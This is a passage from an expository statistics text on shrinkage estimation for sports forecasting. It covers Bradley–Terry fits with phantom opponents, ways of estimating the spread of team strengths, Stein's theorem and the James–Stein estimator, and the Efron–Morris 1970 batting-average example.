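The other method adds a phantom opponent whose log-strength is fixed at zero and gives each real team ρ wins and ρ losses against it. This fixes the scale. It also guarantees finite estimates, because every team has beaten the phantom and lost to it, so a chain of wins leads from each team to every other. For a team that has met only average opponents, the estimate is exactly (*w* + ρ)/(*n* + 2ρ), which is the beta-prior formula with *K* = 2ρ.

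Fang and colleagues describe the same correspondence in general terms. A normal prior leads to a ridge penalty, and a certain beta-type prior leads to maximum likelihood with fictitious results added to the data. For teams close to average, the phantom player and the ridge penalty have nearly the same effect. For extreme teams, the ridge penalty is stronger because its pull keeps growing in proportion to the log-strength, while the phantom player's levels off.

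For the 2025 baseball season, Glickman fitted both of these methods and a ridge penalty, leaving out home advantage. Glickman chose the amount of shrinkage by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the games into ten groups and scores the model's predictions for each group after fitting it to the other nine. The best value of ρ was 40, equivalent to giving each team 80 extra games against an average opponent, which is where the *K* = 80 in the examples above comes from. The best δ was about 1.26. Since each team has 29 opponents, that comes to 73 extra games per team. Both totals are close to the 67 and 70 games that baseball analysts use.

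The log-strengths of some of the teams were:

| Team | Unpooled | Phantom player | Pseudo-games | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee Brewers | 0.386 | 0.258 | 0.263 | 0.240 |
| Toronto Blue Jays | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.207 |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 0.344 | 0.234 | 0.239 | 0.219 |
| Kansas City Royals | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Chicago White Sox | −0.502 | −0.337 | −0.344 | −0.314 |
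| Colorado Rockies | −0.979 | −0.629 | −0.643 | −0.580 |

The phantom player raised Colorado's estimated chance of beating an average team from .273 to .348. Milwaukee's log-strength was 67 percent of its unpooled value and Colorado's was 64 percent, close to the 67 percent that *n*/(*n* + *K*) gives for 162 real games and 80 prior games. So even after a full season, the best predictions came from estimates about a third closer to average than the unpooled ones.

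Toronto and Philadelphia swapped ranks in all three shrunken fits, even though teams play the same number of games. This can happen because shrinkage in a Bradley–Terry fit also moves the estimates for a team's opponents, which changes how much credit the team gets for its schedule. The ranking otherwise changed little, with Milwaukee first and Colorado last in every fit.

Glickman's held-out games came from throughout the season, so this was not a test of forecasting from April results. Glickman also warns that a very small data set may contain too little information for cross-validation to produce a stable estimate of the amount of shrinkage. So in the first weeks of a season, the forecaster usually has to get *K* from another source, such as earlier seasons' results.

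## How the spread of strengths in a league is estimated

The pooled forecasts for the 9–2 team used a between-team spread τ of .058 and a *K* of 80, both from complete seasons. In mid-April a forecaster has about 11 games per team, which provide very little information about τ.

Records from early in a season provide little information about the spread of strengths, as a rough calculation shows. If records are approximately normal, the variance of *J* teams' records has a standard error of √(2/(*J* − 1)) times its expected value, or 26 percent for 30 teams. After 11 games, luck contributes .0227 to that variance and differences in strength contribute only .0034. The standard error of the total is therefore about .0069, twice the contribution from differences in strength.

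| Games played | True variance of strengths (τ²) | Standard error of its estimate | Chance that records vary less than luck alone predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .0034 | .0069 | 34% |
| 40 | .0034 | .0025 | 7% |
| 162 | .0034 | .0013 | under 0.1% |

Even a full season leaves *K* uncertain by a factor of about two. Within one standard error either way in the last row, *K* ranges from about 54 to about 120. Across that range, the forecast for the 9–2 team falls only from 84 further wins to 80, while the unpooled forecast is 123.5. The forecaster therefore needs only a rough value of τ, but 11 games may not be enough to estimate even that.

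### Method of moments and marginal likelihood

The method of moments subtracts the variance that luck should produce from the variance of the records:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{observed variance} - \text{average noise variance}.$$

For baseball, Birnbaum and Tango subtracted the noise variance, .039², from the observed variance, .070². When units have different amounts of data, each has its own noise variance, and the forecaster subtracts the average of these. Brown did this for batters after transforming their batting averages so that the noise variance was 1/(4*N*) after *N* at-bats, whatever the player's ability. The best estimate of the league's center depends on the spread, τ, and the estimate of τ depends on the center, so Brown estimated them alternately and found that one round was almost enough.

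Marginal maximum likelihood instead chooses the τ that makes the whole set of records most probable. If unit *i* has noise variance σ*ᵢ*², its record varies around the league average *m* with variance τ² + σ*ᵢ*², so the likelihood is

$$L(m,\tau)=\prod_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(\tau^2+\sigma_i^2)}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y_i-m)^2}{2(\tau^2+\sigma_i^2)}\right).$$

"Marginal" means that the formula averages over the unknown strengths. Maximizing over the strengths and τ together doesn't work, because the prior density grows without limit when every strength equals the league average and τ shrinks toward zero, however poorly equal strengths fit the results.

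Maximum likelihood and the method of moments give almost the same answer if every unit has the same amount of data. Maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by *J*, while the method of moments divides it by *J* − 1 because the average is also estimated. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common variant, makes the same allowance.

Maximum likelihood and the method of moments can disagree when some units have more data than others, because maximum likelihood gives those units more weight. This is efficient if ability is unrelated to playing time, but in baseball the better hitters bat more. In the first half of 2005, the pitchers in Brown's sample had about 25 at-bats each and hit .153, while the other players had about 158 and hit .255. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ was small because it depended mostly on the regular hitters, whose averages were close together. The resulting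 estimates for all players were therefore almost the same, and they forecast worse than those from the method of moments, which weighted players equally and gave a larger τ.

### Estimates of exactly zero

The method of moments gives a negative variance whenever the records vary less than luck alone predicts. Since a variance can't be negative, analysts usually replace the estimate with zero. Maximum likelihood gives zero in that case without any adjustment, because the likelihood is highest at τ = 0. By the calculation above, the estimate would be zero in about a third of baseball seasons after 11 games, even though the teams differ in strength.

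With τ at zero, partial pooling becomes complete pooling. *A Hierarchical Model for the Ages of Galactic Halo White Dwarfs* (2017) notes the same problem in astronomy, where a zero estimate would assign every star in the sample the same age. The forecasts can also change abruptly. The 9–2 team's estimate is .500 if the records have a standard deviation of .150, just under the .151 expected from luck, but .541 if the standard deviation is .162.

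In April, giving every team the league average is only slightly less accurate than using the best possible weight, with a typical error of .058 instead of .054. Overestimating τ² by one standard error would reduce accuracy more, because it would put 31 percent of the weight on each team's record instead of 13 percent, for a typical error of about .062.

The more serious problem, which *Analysis of variance* warns about, is that setting such a variance to zero makes the individual estimates look more precise than they are. With τ at zero, the model treats every team's strength as known exactly, so the only uncertainty in a forecast of 151 games is outcome noise, with a standard deviation of about 6 wins. If τ is .058, uncertainty about the team's strength raises the standard deviation to about 10 wins.

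One way to avoid an estimate of zero is to multiply the likelihood by a function that equals zero at τ = 0. The white-dwarf study does this by maximizing over log τ instead of τ, which multiplies the likelihood by τ. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, recommends a gamma prior with shape 2, which is also roughly proportional to τ near zero. The estimate can then be very small if the data support a small value, but never exactly zero.

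With few games, however, the extra factor of τ largely determines the estimated spread. If the records of 30 teams vary exactly as much as they would by luck alone, they give no evidence that the teams differ, and maximum likelihood gives a team's own record no weight. The extra factor raises that weight to nearly a fifth, which is more than the 13 percent that suits baseball after 11 games.

### Putting a prior on the spread

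A forecaster can give τ a prior and average over its posterior instead of choosing one value. The weight on a team's record is then the posterior average of τ²/(τ² + σ²), which is above zero even if zero is the most likely value of τ. The forecasts also include the uncertainty about τ.

Priors that look neutral can strongly affect the estimated spread. Gelman (2006) explains in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that the data can never rule out a spread of zero, because the likelihood doesn't fall to zero there. A flat prior on log τ puts infinite weight on values near zero, so the posterior concentrates at zero whatever the data are. Software examples often used an inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a tiny number such as 0.001. If the data are consistent with a small spread, the results depend heavily on which number the user picks.

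Gelman illustrated this with data on test-coaching programs in eight schools. With a flat prior on τ itself, the plausible values of τ ranged up to about 20 test points, with a tail beyond that. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 gave lower values of τ and pulled the schools' estimates closer together. Gelman recommends the flat prior on τ in general, but it requires at least three groups. With only four or five, it tends to overestimate τ and therefore shrink the groups' estimates too little.

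For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests the half-*t* family, whose density is highest at zero and declines slowly. One member is the half-Cauchy, with density proportional to 1/(τ² + *A*²), where *A* sets the scale. Polson and Scott's *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* also argues for the half-Cauchy as a default in place of the inverse-gamma. The 2018 blog post favors a half-normal prior with scale 1, which has a thinner tail. *Hierarchical Models*, a set of online notes, uses a normal prior with scale 1 for 18 batters from the 1970 season.

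The choice of method for estimating τ, the standard deviation of strengths, matters less with hundreds of units. Brown tried a flat prior on τ² for 567 batters and got almost the same estimates as with maximum likelihood. Estimating τ is harder for a league of 30 teams in April. On the log-odds scale, a τ of 1 means that a team one standard deviation above average beats an average team 73 percent of the time. Baseball's τ is below 0.25, so a half-normal prior with scale 1 allows far too much variation, and 11 games per team are too few to rule most of it out.

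The forecaster can do better by using prior knowledge of the league. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends this when there are few groups. The user centers the prior on a variance that earlier research suggests is plausible, and narrows it if that research is reliable. The paper keeps the inverse-gamma shape, but Gelman objected mainly to the supposedly uninformative version of it.

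### The previous season as a prior

Phelan and Whelan built their prior for each baseball season from the season before. Their model has three levels:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tau &\sim \text{Gamma}, \text{ based on the previous season},\\
\lambda_i &\sim \text{Normal}(0,\tau^2) \text{ for each team } i,\\
\text{results} &\sim \text{Bradley–Terry}(\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_J).
\end{aligned}$$

All the log-strengths have the same prior, so no team starts with an advantage. Information from earlier seasons enters only at the top level, where it affects how much teams are likely to differ but not which teams are likely to be good.

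Phelan and Whelan wanted a prior that treats all teams alike, treats wins and losses symmetrically and stays the same if a team leaves the league. They considered two families that meet these conditions. One is the normal distribution on log-strengths. The other is a beta distribution on a team's chance of beating an imaginary average opponent, which amounts to adding games against Glickman's phantom player. The two have very similar shapes, and Phelan and Whelan chose the normal because it requires the fewest assumptions for a given variance.

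To set the top level, they fitted the previous season by unpooled maximum likelihood and took the root mean square of the log-strengths as their estimate τ̂. (They write σ for the spread and *N* for the number of teams.) From the curvature of the log-posterior, they approximated the standard error of τ̂ as τ̂/√(2*J*), or 13 percent of τ̂ for 30 teams. The estimates were:

| Season | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
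|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated spread (log-odds) | 0.264 | 0.267 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.235 | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| Standard error | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.034 |

They then chose a gamma distribution with mean τ̂ and variance τ̂²/(2*J*). A gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate *b* has mean *a*/*b* and variance *a*/*b*², so the shape must be 2*J* and the rate 2*J*/τ̂. For the 2017 season, the shape is 60 and the rate is 60/0.262, or about 229.

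The paper prints the rate as 2*J*/τ̂², which is inconsistent with its definition. With that rate, the prior mean for 2017 would be 0.262², or 0.069, equivalent to about 850 prior games. Even after a full season, a team's estimated log-strength would be less than a fifth of its unpooled value. In the published 2017 results, the standard deviation of the log-strengths is 0.19, about 70 percent of the unpooled estimates' 0.27. That is close to what the correct rate implies, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

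The gamma prior is narrow enough to keep τ in a sensible range from the first week of the season. Even at the end of 2017, the posterior for τ looked much like the prior. Any error in the previous season's estimate therefore carries over almost unchanged into the April forecasts.

### Removing the noise from last year's estimate

There is such an error, because the unpooled log-strengths vary partly through luck, and their root mean square includes that variation. Phelan and Whelan don't correct for it, but a rough correction is easy to calculate from their figures. After 162 games between evenly matched teams, an estimated log-strength has a sampling variance of about 4/162, or 0.0247. Subtracting this from the 2016 estimate gives

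$$\tau^2 \approx 0.262^2 - 0.0247 = 0.0440,$$

so τ is about 0.21 instead of 0.262. On the log-odds scale, *K* is about 4/τ², which makes the prior worth about 91 games instead of 58. The 9–2 team's estimate falls from .551 to .534, or by two to three wins over the remaining 151 games.

A single season gives only a rough estimate of the spread, so it helps to combine several. The seven estimates have a standard deviation of 0.025, less than the standard error of any of them, so they are no evidence that the league's true spread changed between 2010 and 2016. Averaging the seven variances and subtracting the noise gives a τ of 0.22 and a *K* of 80, the same *K* that Glickman obtained by cross-validation for 2025. The exact match is partly luck, since either figure could easily have been 15 games higher or lower.

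Phelan and Whelan preferred the simpler calculation, but they mention an alternative that would have handled the noise automatically. It fits the full hierarchical model to the previous season, starting from a weak prior on τ, and uses the resulting posterior as the next season's prior.

### Choosing the amount of pooling on held-out data

A forecaster can use cross-validation, as Glickman did for the 2025 season, to set the amount of shrinkage without estimating τ. Glickman recommends looking at the whole curve of held-out scores as well as its best point, because a flat curve means that many amounts of shrinkage would predict about equally well. Glickman also advises holding out data to match the forecasting task. For April forecasts, that suggests fitting the model to the first weeks of several past seasons and scoring it on the rest of each season.

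In the early weeks of a season, there are too few games to estimate the spread of strengths from that season alone. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) estimates basketball players' contributions from video of old games, using a ridge penalty. In most seasons, cross-validation chose almost exactly the same penalty as a formula based on the share of games that had been logged. The exception was 1994–95, which had only ten logged games and in which the two penalties differed by nearly a fifth. The paper attributes the difference to noise and considers that season's player estimates unreliable with either penalty.

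With more data, how the shrinkage is set may matter little. In *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, Guan and Tung compared two models on 5,135 games of this team video game, played by 74 professional teams from 2024 to 2026. The first was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty on team strengths. They chose the penalty from a grid of values by fitting the model to the first 75 percent of the training games and scoring it on the rest. The second was a linear model that estimated the variance of team strengths by restricted maximum likelihood and then shrank each team's strength according to its number of games.

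On 912 later games, the grid-tuned model had a mean squared error of 0.2261 and the restricted-likelihood model had 0.2274, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.32). Forecasting .500 for every game would give 0.25. When Guan and Tung refitted both models before every game, the mean squared errors over 4,605 games were 0.2208 and 0.2210, respectively.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the shrinkage was set, because the models differed in three other ways:

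- The grid-tuned model used only wins and losses. The other used a weighted combination of the result and the margins in gold, kills and towers.
- The grid-tuned model produced probabilities directly, while the other needed a second step to convert predicted margins into probabilities. Changing how they fitted that step improved its score from 0.2274 to 0.2263, which removes most of the gap.
- Both models tracked recent form, but only the grid-tuned model chose from the data how quickly old results should lose weight.

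The scores also changed little with the size of the penalty. In the game-by-game test, the grid search chose a penalty of 4, equivalent to about 16 prior games. On the games used for tuning, its log loss and those for penalties of 2 and 8, or about 8 and 32 prior games, were all within 0.005 of one another. With restricted likelihood, one of the three optimization routines often stopped at a point that was not a maximum. With this much data, though, none of the variance estimates that Guan and Tung used was zero.

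Held-out data can also show that pooling is unnecessary. In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) worked out when it is worthwhile for a player to challenge an umpire's ball or strike call, which Major League Baseball began allowing in 2026. Their method needed four sets of estimates, each divided into many categories. For each set they chose a pooling strength, measured in imaginary pitches, from ten candidates between 0 (no pooling) and 10,000.

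They chose the strength for the runs a team can expect to score from each game situation by using 2023 data to predict 2024, and 2023–2024 data to predict 2025. The best strength was 100 pitches. They chose the strengths for the distributions of pitch locations by dividing 1,442 games from 2026 into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. This gave strengths of 30 for batters' challenges and 10 for pitchers' and catchers' challenges.

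For the fourth set, which describes the challenge opportunities still to come in a game, the best strength was 0. That set had 212,420 called pitches in 120 categories, or about 1,770 per category on average. Adding 30 imaginary pitches to an average category gives the pooled average a weight of less than 2 percent. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found that a strength of 30 would have been worse by only 0.05 runs in total over the 1,442 games.

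## Why shrinking lowers total error even without a true prior

The case for partial pooling so far relies on team strengths being drawn from a distribution with some center and spread τ. Shrinking can lower total error even if this year's strengths are fixed values that came from no distribution. In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein proved that with three or more unknown means, some shrinkage estimator has a lower expected total error than maximum likelihood, whatever the true means are.

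### Stein's theorem

Suppose each of *J* units has a record *yᵢ* equal to its true strength θ*ᵢ* plus independent, normally distributed luck with the same known variance σ². The forecaster estimates all *J* strengths, and the total error is the sum of the squared errors. Maximum likelihood uses each unit's record as the estimate of its strength, so its expected total error is *J*σ² whatever the true strengths are.

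An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator never has a higher expected error and sometimes has a lower one. *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein, 1956) proved that maximum likelihood is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. Erich Lehmann, who had worked on the same question, told Brown and Zhao that he was "stunned with disbelief" when he heard the result (*A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage*, 2012).

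Stein's original estimator contained two constants that the proof left open. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula:

$$\hat\theta_i = m + \left(1-\frac{(J-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (y_j-m)^2}\right)(y_i-m).$$

Here *m* is any guess the forecaster makes before seeing the records. The sum in the denominator measures how far the records lie from that guess. If the sum is close to *J*σ², which is about what luck alone would produce, the factor in parentheses is close to zero and the estimates stay near *m*. If the sum is much larger, the estimates stay near the records. The fraction being subtracted replaces σ²/(τ² + σ²) from the normal version of partial pooling, but it is calculated from the records, without a prior.

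The expected total error of the James–Stein estimates is at most

$$\sigma^2\left(J-\frac{(J-2)^2}{J-2+\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\sum_i(\theta_i-m)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The *J* term is the error of maximum likelihood, and the fraction is the amount by which shrinking reduces it. Δ is the total squared distance of the true strengths from the guess *m*, divided by the noise variance. If every strength equals *m*, Δ is zero and the total error is 2σ², whatever the value of *J*. As Δ grows, the reduction gets smaller but never reaches zero.

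In *Rethinking Mean Square Error*, Vos (2024) simulated 14 equal means with a noise variance of 1 and a guess of zero. The last column is the bound from the formula.

| Distance of each mean from the guess | Maximum likelihood | James–Stein | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 | 14.00 | 4.45 | 4.71 |
| 1.25 | 14.00 | 9.58 | 9.75 |
| 2.00 | 14.00 | 11.83 | 11.88 |
| 2.50 | 14.00 | 12.53 | 12.55 |

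When the means are half a standard error from the guess, shrinking removes two thirds of the error. At two and a half standard errors it removes a tenth, and at ten it would remove less than 1 percent.

### Why the number is three

The proof is short. Set σ = 1 and *m* = 0, write *S* for the sum of the squared records, and consider the estimates (1 − *c*/*S*)*yᵢ* for some constant *c*. Expanding the total squared error gives

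$$\sum_i (y_i-\theta_i)^2 \;-\; 2c\sum_i\frac{y_i(y_i-\theta_i)}{S} \;+\; \frac{c^2}{S}.$$

The first term has expected value *J*. For the middle term, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, uses an identity that follows from integrating the normal density by parts. The expected value of (*yᵢ* − θ*ᵢ*) times a smooth function of the records equals the expected value of that function's derivative with respect to *yᵢ*. The derivative of *yᵢ*/*S* is 1/*S* − 2*yᵢ*²/*S*², and these add up to (*J* − 2)/*S* over all the units. The expected total error is therefore

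$$J-\bigl[2c(J-2)-c^2\bigr]\,E\!\left[\frac1S\right].$$

The true means affect only the size of E[1/*S*], which is always positive. So shrinking helps whenever the bracket is positive, which requires *c* to be between 0 and 2(*J* − 2). Such a *c* exists only with three or more means, and the best choice is then *c* = *J* − 2, which gives the James–Stein formula.

Brown and Zhao explain the same number with geometry. They treat the *J* records as a single point in *J*-dimensional space, with the guess at the origin. Luck moves this point away from the true one, and when there are many dimensions, nearly all of that movement is at right angles to the line from the origin to the truth. The origin, the truth and the observed point therefore form roughly a right triangle, whose longest side runs from the origin to the observed point. Moving the estimate back along that side brings it closer to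 the truth. For a typical observation, the best move is a fraction (*J* − 1)/*S* of the way to the origin. Allowing for the small part of luck's movement that lies along the line to the truth reduces *J* − 1 to *J* − 2, so shrinking gains nothing in two dimensions.

Stephen Stigler offered a more statistical intuition in 1990, and Vassend, Sober and Fitelson retell it in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*. Imagine a graph with one point per team, showing its record on the horizontal axis and its true strength on the vertical. Least squares can fit two different lines to these points. The line that best predicts records from strengths is, on average, the 45-degree line on which the two are equal, because records are unbiased estimates of strength. Maximum likelihood uses that line to estimate each team's strength. But the forecaster knows the record and wants the strength,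 so he should use the line that best predicts strengths from records. That line is flatter because some of the variation in records is luck.

If the line has to pass through the guess *m*, its slope is

$$\frac{\sum_i (y_i-m)(\theta_i-m)}{\sum_i (y_i-m)^2}.$$

The forecaster can't calculate the numerator without knowing the strengths, but its expected value is *J*σ² less than the denominator's. Subtracting *J*σ² from the denominator therefore gives an estimate of the numerator, and the slope becomes 1 − *J*σ²/Σ(*yᵢ* − *m*)². This is the James–Stein factor with *J* in place of *J* − 2. Kasy (2025), in *Shrinkage in the Normal means model*, lists this reverse regression as one of several ways to derive almost exactly the James–Stein estimator. The derivation doesn't require the strengths to come from a prior.

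### Shrinking toward the group average

A forecaster without a good guess can shrink toward the average of the records, ȳ, as Dennis Lindley suggested. The formula becomes

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar y + \left(1-\frac{(J-3)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}\right)(y_i-\bar y).$$

Estimating the center uses up one more dimension, so *J* − 3 replaces *J* − 2 and the guarantee requires at least four units. The error bound changes in the same way, with Δ now measured from the average of the true strengths. The saving now depends on how close the strengths are to one another instead of on the quality of a guess. In Vos's example the 14 means were all equal, so this version would have had an expected error of 3 in every row of the table.

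In both versions, the factor can become negative if the records vary less than expected from luck alone, and the formula then places above-average units below the average. In one of Vos's simulated samples the factor was −0.291, which reversed the sign of all 14 estimates. Replacing negative factors with zero lowers the expected error for every set of true means, so the James–Stein estimator is inadmissible. *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2025) constructs a class of estimators that beat it. The known improvements are small, so Vassend and colleagues consider the simple formula reasonable in practice.

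If the strengths do come from a normal prior, the forecaster loses little by having to estimate its spread. With ten units and τ equal to σ, the expected error of James–Stein is 20 percent higher than that of a forecaster who knows τ, according to the textbook chapter.

The loss is larger, relative to what is achievable, for a baseball league in April. After 11 games, the same calculation for 30 teams and a guess of .500 gives James–Stein a typical error of about .065. That is less than half the .151 error from using the teams' own records, but more than the .058 error from guessing .500 for every team. Stein's theorem compares shrinking only with maximum likelihood. No similar theorem could show that shrinking always beats a constant guess, because a constant guess has no error when it is right.

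### The 1970 batting test

In 1972 the statistician John Tukey told a meeting in Montreal that gains from shrinkage methods would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris answered with worked examples. In the best known, they took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and forecast each player's batting average for the rest of the year.

They first converted the averages to a scale on which luck has a standard deviation close to 1 for every player. One unit on that scale is about .066 of batting average for a typical player. They then shrank the converted averages toward the group's average, keeping 21 percent of each player's deviation. This is the same as adding about 170 imaginary at-bats of average hitting to each record.

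| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein forecast | Rest of season | At-bats in rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 | 367 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 | 426 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 | 521 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 | 275 |
| Berry | .311 | .273 | .273 | 418 |
| Spencer | .311 | .273 | .270 | 466 |
| Kessinger | .289 | .268 | .263 | 586 |
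| L. Alvarado | .267 | .264 | .210 | 138 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 | 510 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 | 200 |
| Unser | .222 | .254 | .264 | 277 |
| Williams | .222 | .254 | .256 | 270 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 | 435 |
| Petrocelli | .222 | .254 | .264 | 538 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 | 186 |
| Campaneris | .200 | .249 | .285 | 558 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 | 408 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 | 70 |

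On the converted scale, the players' own averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the James–Stein forecasts had 5.01. In batting-average terms, the typical error fell from about .065 to .035. The James–Stein forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. For Clemente, the two errors were nearly equal, at .054 and .056.

Efron and Morris chose the 18 players by their number of at-bats, not at random. The formula requires equal variances, so every player needed the same number. Efron and Morris also wanted to include Roberto Clemente, because he was known to be an exceptional hitter and an extreme player should make the test harder for shrinkage. The *New York Times* of 26 April listed Clemente with 45 at-bats, and the other 17 were all the players listed with exactly 45 in that issue or the next week's. This rule prevented Efron and Morris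 from picking players because their averages later moved toward the group's. They do say that they chose their examples expecting the method to work well, and that these were the only ones they tried.

Most of the improvement came from giving little weight to each player's 45 at-bats, and the exact amount of shrinkage mattered little. Forecasting the group's average for all 18 players would have given a total squared error of about 5.7, only slightly worse than the 5.01 with shrinkage. The players' early averages varied barely more than expected from luck alone, with a sum of squared deviations of about 19 against an expected 17. Eighteen players are also too few to establish how large the gain usually is, and a later study of the 2005 season used several hundred.

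In another of their examples, shrinkage clearly beat both the raw estimates and a single assumed rate. They estimated how often a standard statistical test, designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time, actually does so at 17 sample sizes. They simulated 500 trials at each size and could also calculate the true rates exactly. In units of the noise variance, the total squared error was 18.9 for the simulated rates, 23.4 for assuming 5 percent throughout, and 10.2 for shrinking the simulated rates toward 5 percent.

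### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem concerns only the total error, so the error for a particular unit can rise. Stein pointed out that this is unavoidable, because no estimator of a single mean beats maximum likelihood for every value of that mean. A unit's error rises most when it is far from the guess and the rest are close to it. Suppose one of *J* units lies √*J* standard errors away and the others lie exactly at the guess. The estimator then moves the distant unit's estimate about halfway to the guess, which makes its squared error roughly *J*/4 noise variances, compared with 1 under maximum likelihood. For the 18 batters, Efron and Morris put the worst possible expected error for one player at 4.6 times that of the player's own average.

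The textbook chapter has a milder example with ten means, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Over 1,000 simulations, James–Stein lowered the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. It improved the estimates of all nine similar means but raised the squared error for the outlying one from 1.08 to 2.04. Rules that limit how far an extreme unit's estimate can move prevent this, but they reduce total error slightly less.

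The guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over to other measures of error. Stein warned that little or no improvement may be possible when estimates are scored by the largest single error among the units. James and Stein did show that a suitable amount of shrinkage still does better if the penalty levels off as the total error grows, so the result doesn't depend on squared error's heavy penalty for large misses. They also extended it to non-normal data, but without a formula they could seriously recommend. According to Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, attempts to cover Poisson counts or other losses produced encouraging large-sample results but no comparable guarantee for finite samples. Wins and hits are counts too, so the theorem holds only as an approximation for sports records.

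Vos objects to squared error itself and judges estimators by how well they distinguish one set of means from another. He used the 14-mean simulation to test the hypothesis that every mean was 1.25, at the 5 percent level. When every mean was actually 1.50, the test based on James–Stein estimates rejected the hypothesis only 3.8 percent of the time, less often than when the hypothesis was true. The test based on maximum likelihood rejected it 7.3 percent of the time. This is a good reason not to use shrunken estimates for such tests, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster whose score depends on how close the estimates are.

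Unequal amounts of data cause a more practical difficulty. *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) uses an adapted version of the classical formula for its own problem because the original assumes equal variances and independent estimates. Dividing each record by its standard error makes the variances equal, and Stein's theorem then applies to the rescaled errors. But the formula moves every rescaled record by the same proportion, so a batter with 20 at-bats keeps the same fraction of his deviation from the guess as one with 200. Partial pooling with a separate weight for each unit, as in the toxoplasmosis example, is more sensible, but the forecaster then relies on the assumed prior more than on the theorem.

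### Pooling unrelated quantities

The proof does not require the units to be related. Efron and Morris later illustrated this by adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. If 40 percent of a sample of cars are foreign, the average of the 19 proportions is about 27 percent, and the formula moves the estimate for cars toward that average. Many people find this senseless because the batters have no influence on which cars people in Chicago drive.

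Vassend and colleagues add that the estimates depend on an arbitrary choice of how to describe the data. Someone who recorded the same sample as 60 percent domestic cars would also pull that figure down toward the batting averages, so the estimated shares of foreign and domestic cars would add up to less than 100 percent. The same problem arises within baseball if one records Clemente's failure rate, .600, alongside everyone else's batting average. Shrinking lowers the expected total error for whichever list of quantities one chooses, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one list over another.

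Vos raises a related problem with units, using as an example the atomic weight of tin, the height of Mount Rainier and the number of Chevrolets in Chicago. Adding squared errors in feet to squared errors in cars gives a meaningless total. Dividing each error by its standard error removes the units, but the forecaster then has to care equally about one standard error in each quantity.

The usual reply is that the theorem is about the expected sum of all 19 squared errors, which shrinking lowers, and not about the error for the cars alone. A forecaster therefore has reason to consult the batting averages if the goal is to minimize that sum, but not if the goal is only to estimate the share of foreign cars. Vassend and colleagues conclude that the choice between the methods depends on the forecaster's goal as well as on the evidence.

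That conclusion conflicts with a common Bayesian view. Given the data, minimizing expected total error splits into a separate problem for each quantity, so a forecaster who believes that the batters carry no information about the cars should ignore the batters when estimating the cars, even if only the total matters. Stein's theorem averages error over the records that luck might have produced, while the Bayesian averages it over the true values that remain plausible given the actual records. A Bayesian who gives all 19 quantities a common prior assumes that they resemble one another, which is reasonable for batters but not for batters and cars.

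The error bound makes the dispute less important in practice. Three unrelated quantities will rarely lie close to a common guess, measured in standard errors. If each lies ten standard errors away, Δ is 300 and the saving is 1/301 of one noise variance, or about 0.1 percent of the total error, compared with 71 percent in the batting test. Shrinking unrelated quantities therefore barely changes the total error, and large savings require true values that are close together relative to the noise.

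When the true values are that close, shrinking improves almost every individual estimate, which largely removes the conflict between lowering total error and estimating each value well. Vassend and colleagues argue that a forecaster can often judge from background knowledge whether the true values are close, as with the average heights of people in northern European countries or the abilities of major league batters.

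## From estimated strengths to forecast probabilities

With a prior worth 80 games, the 9–2 team has an estimated strength of .538, but its true strength could plausibly be anywhere from about .44 to .64. A hierarchical forecast shrinks the estimate toward the league average and averages over the remaining uncertainty, though a forecaster can do either without the other.

### Averaging over plausible strengths

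A plug-in forecast treats one estimated strength as if it were the true one. A posterior predictive forecast uses every strength θ that is still plausible given the results *y*:

$$P(\text{future results}\mid y)=\int P(\text{future results}\mid\theta)\;p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

The forecaster calculates how likely the future results would be at each possible strength, then averages these probabilities, weighting each by the posterior probability of that strength.

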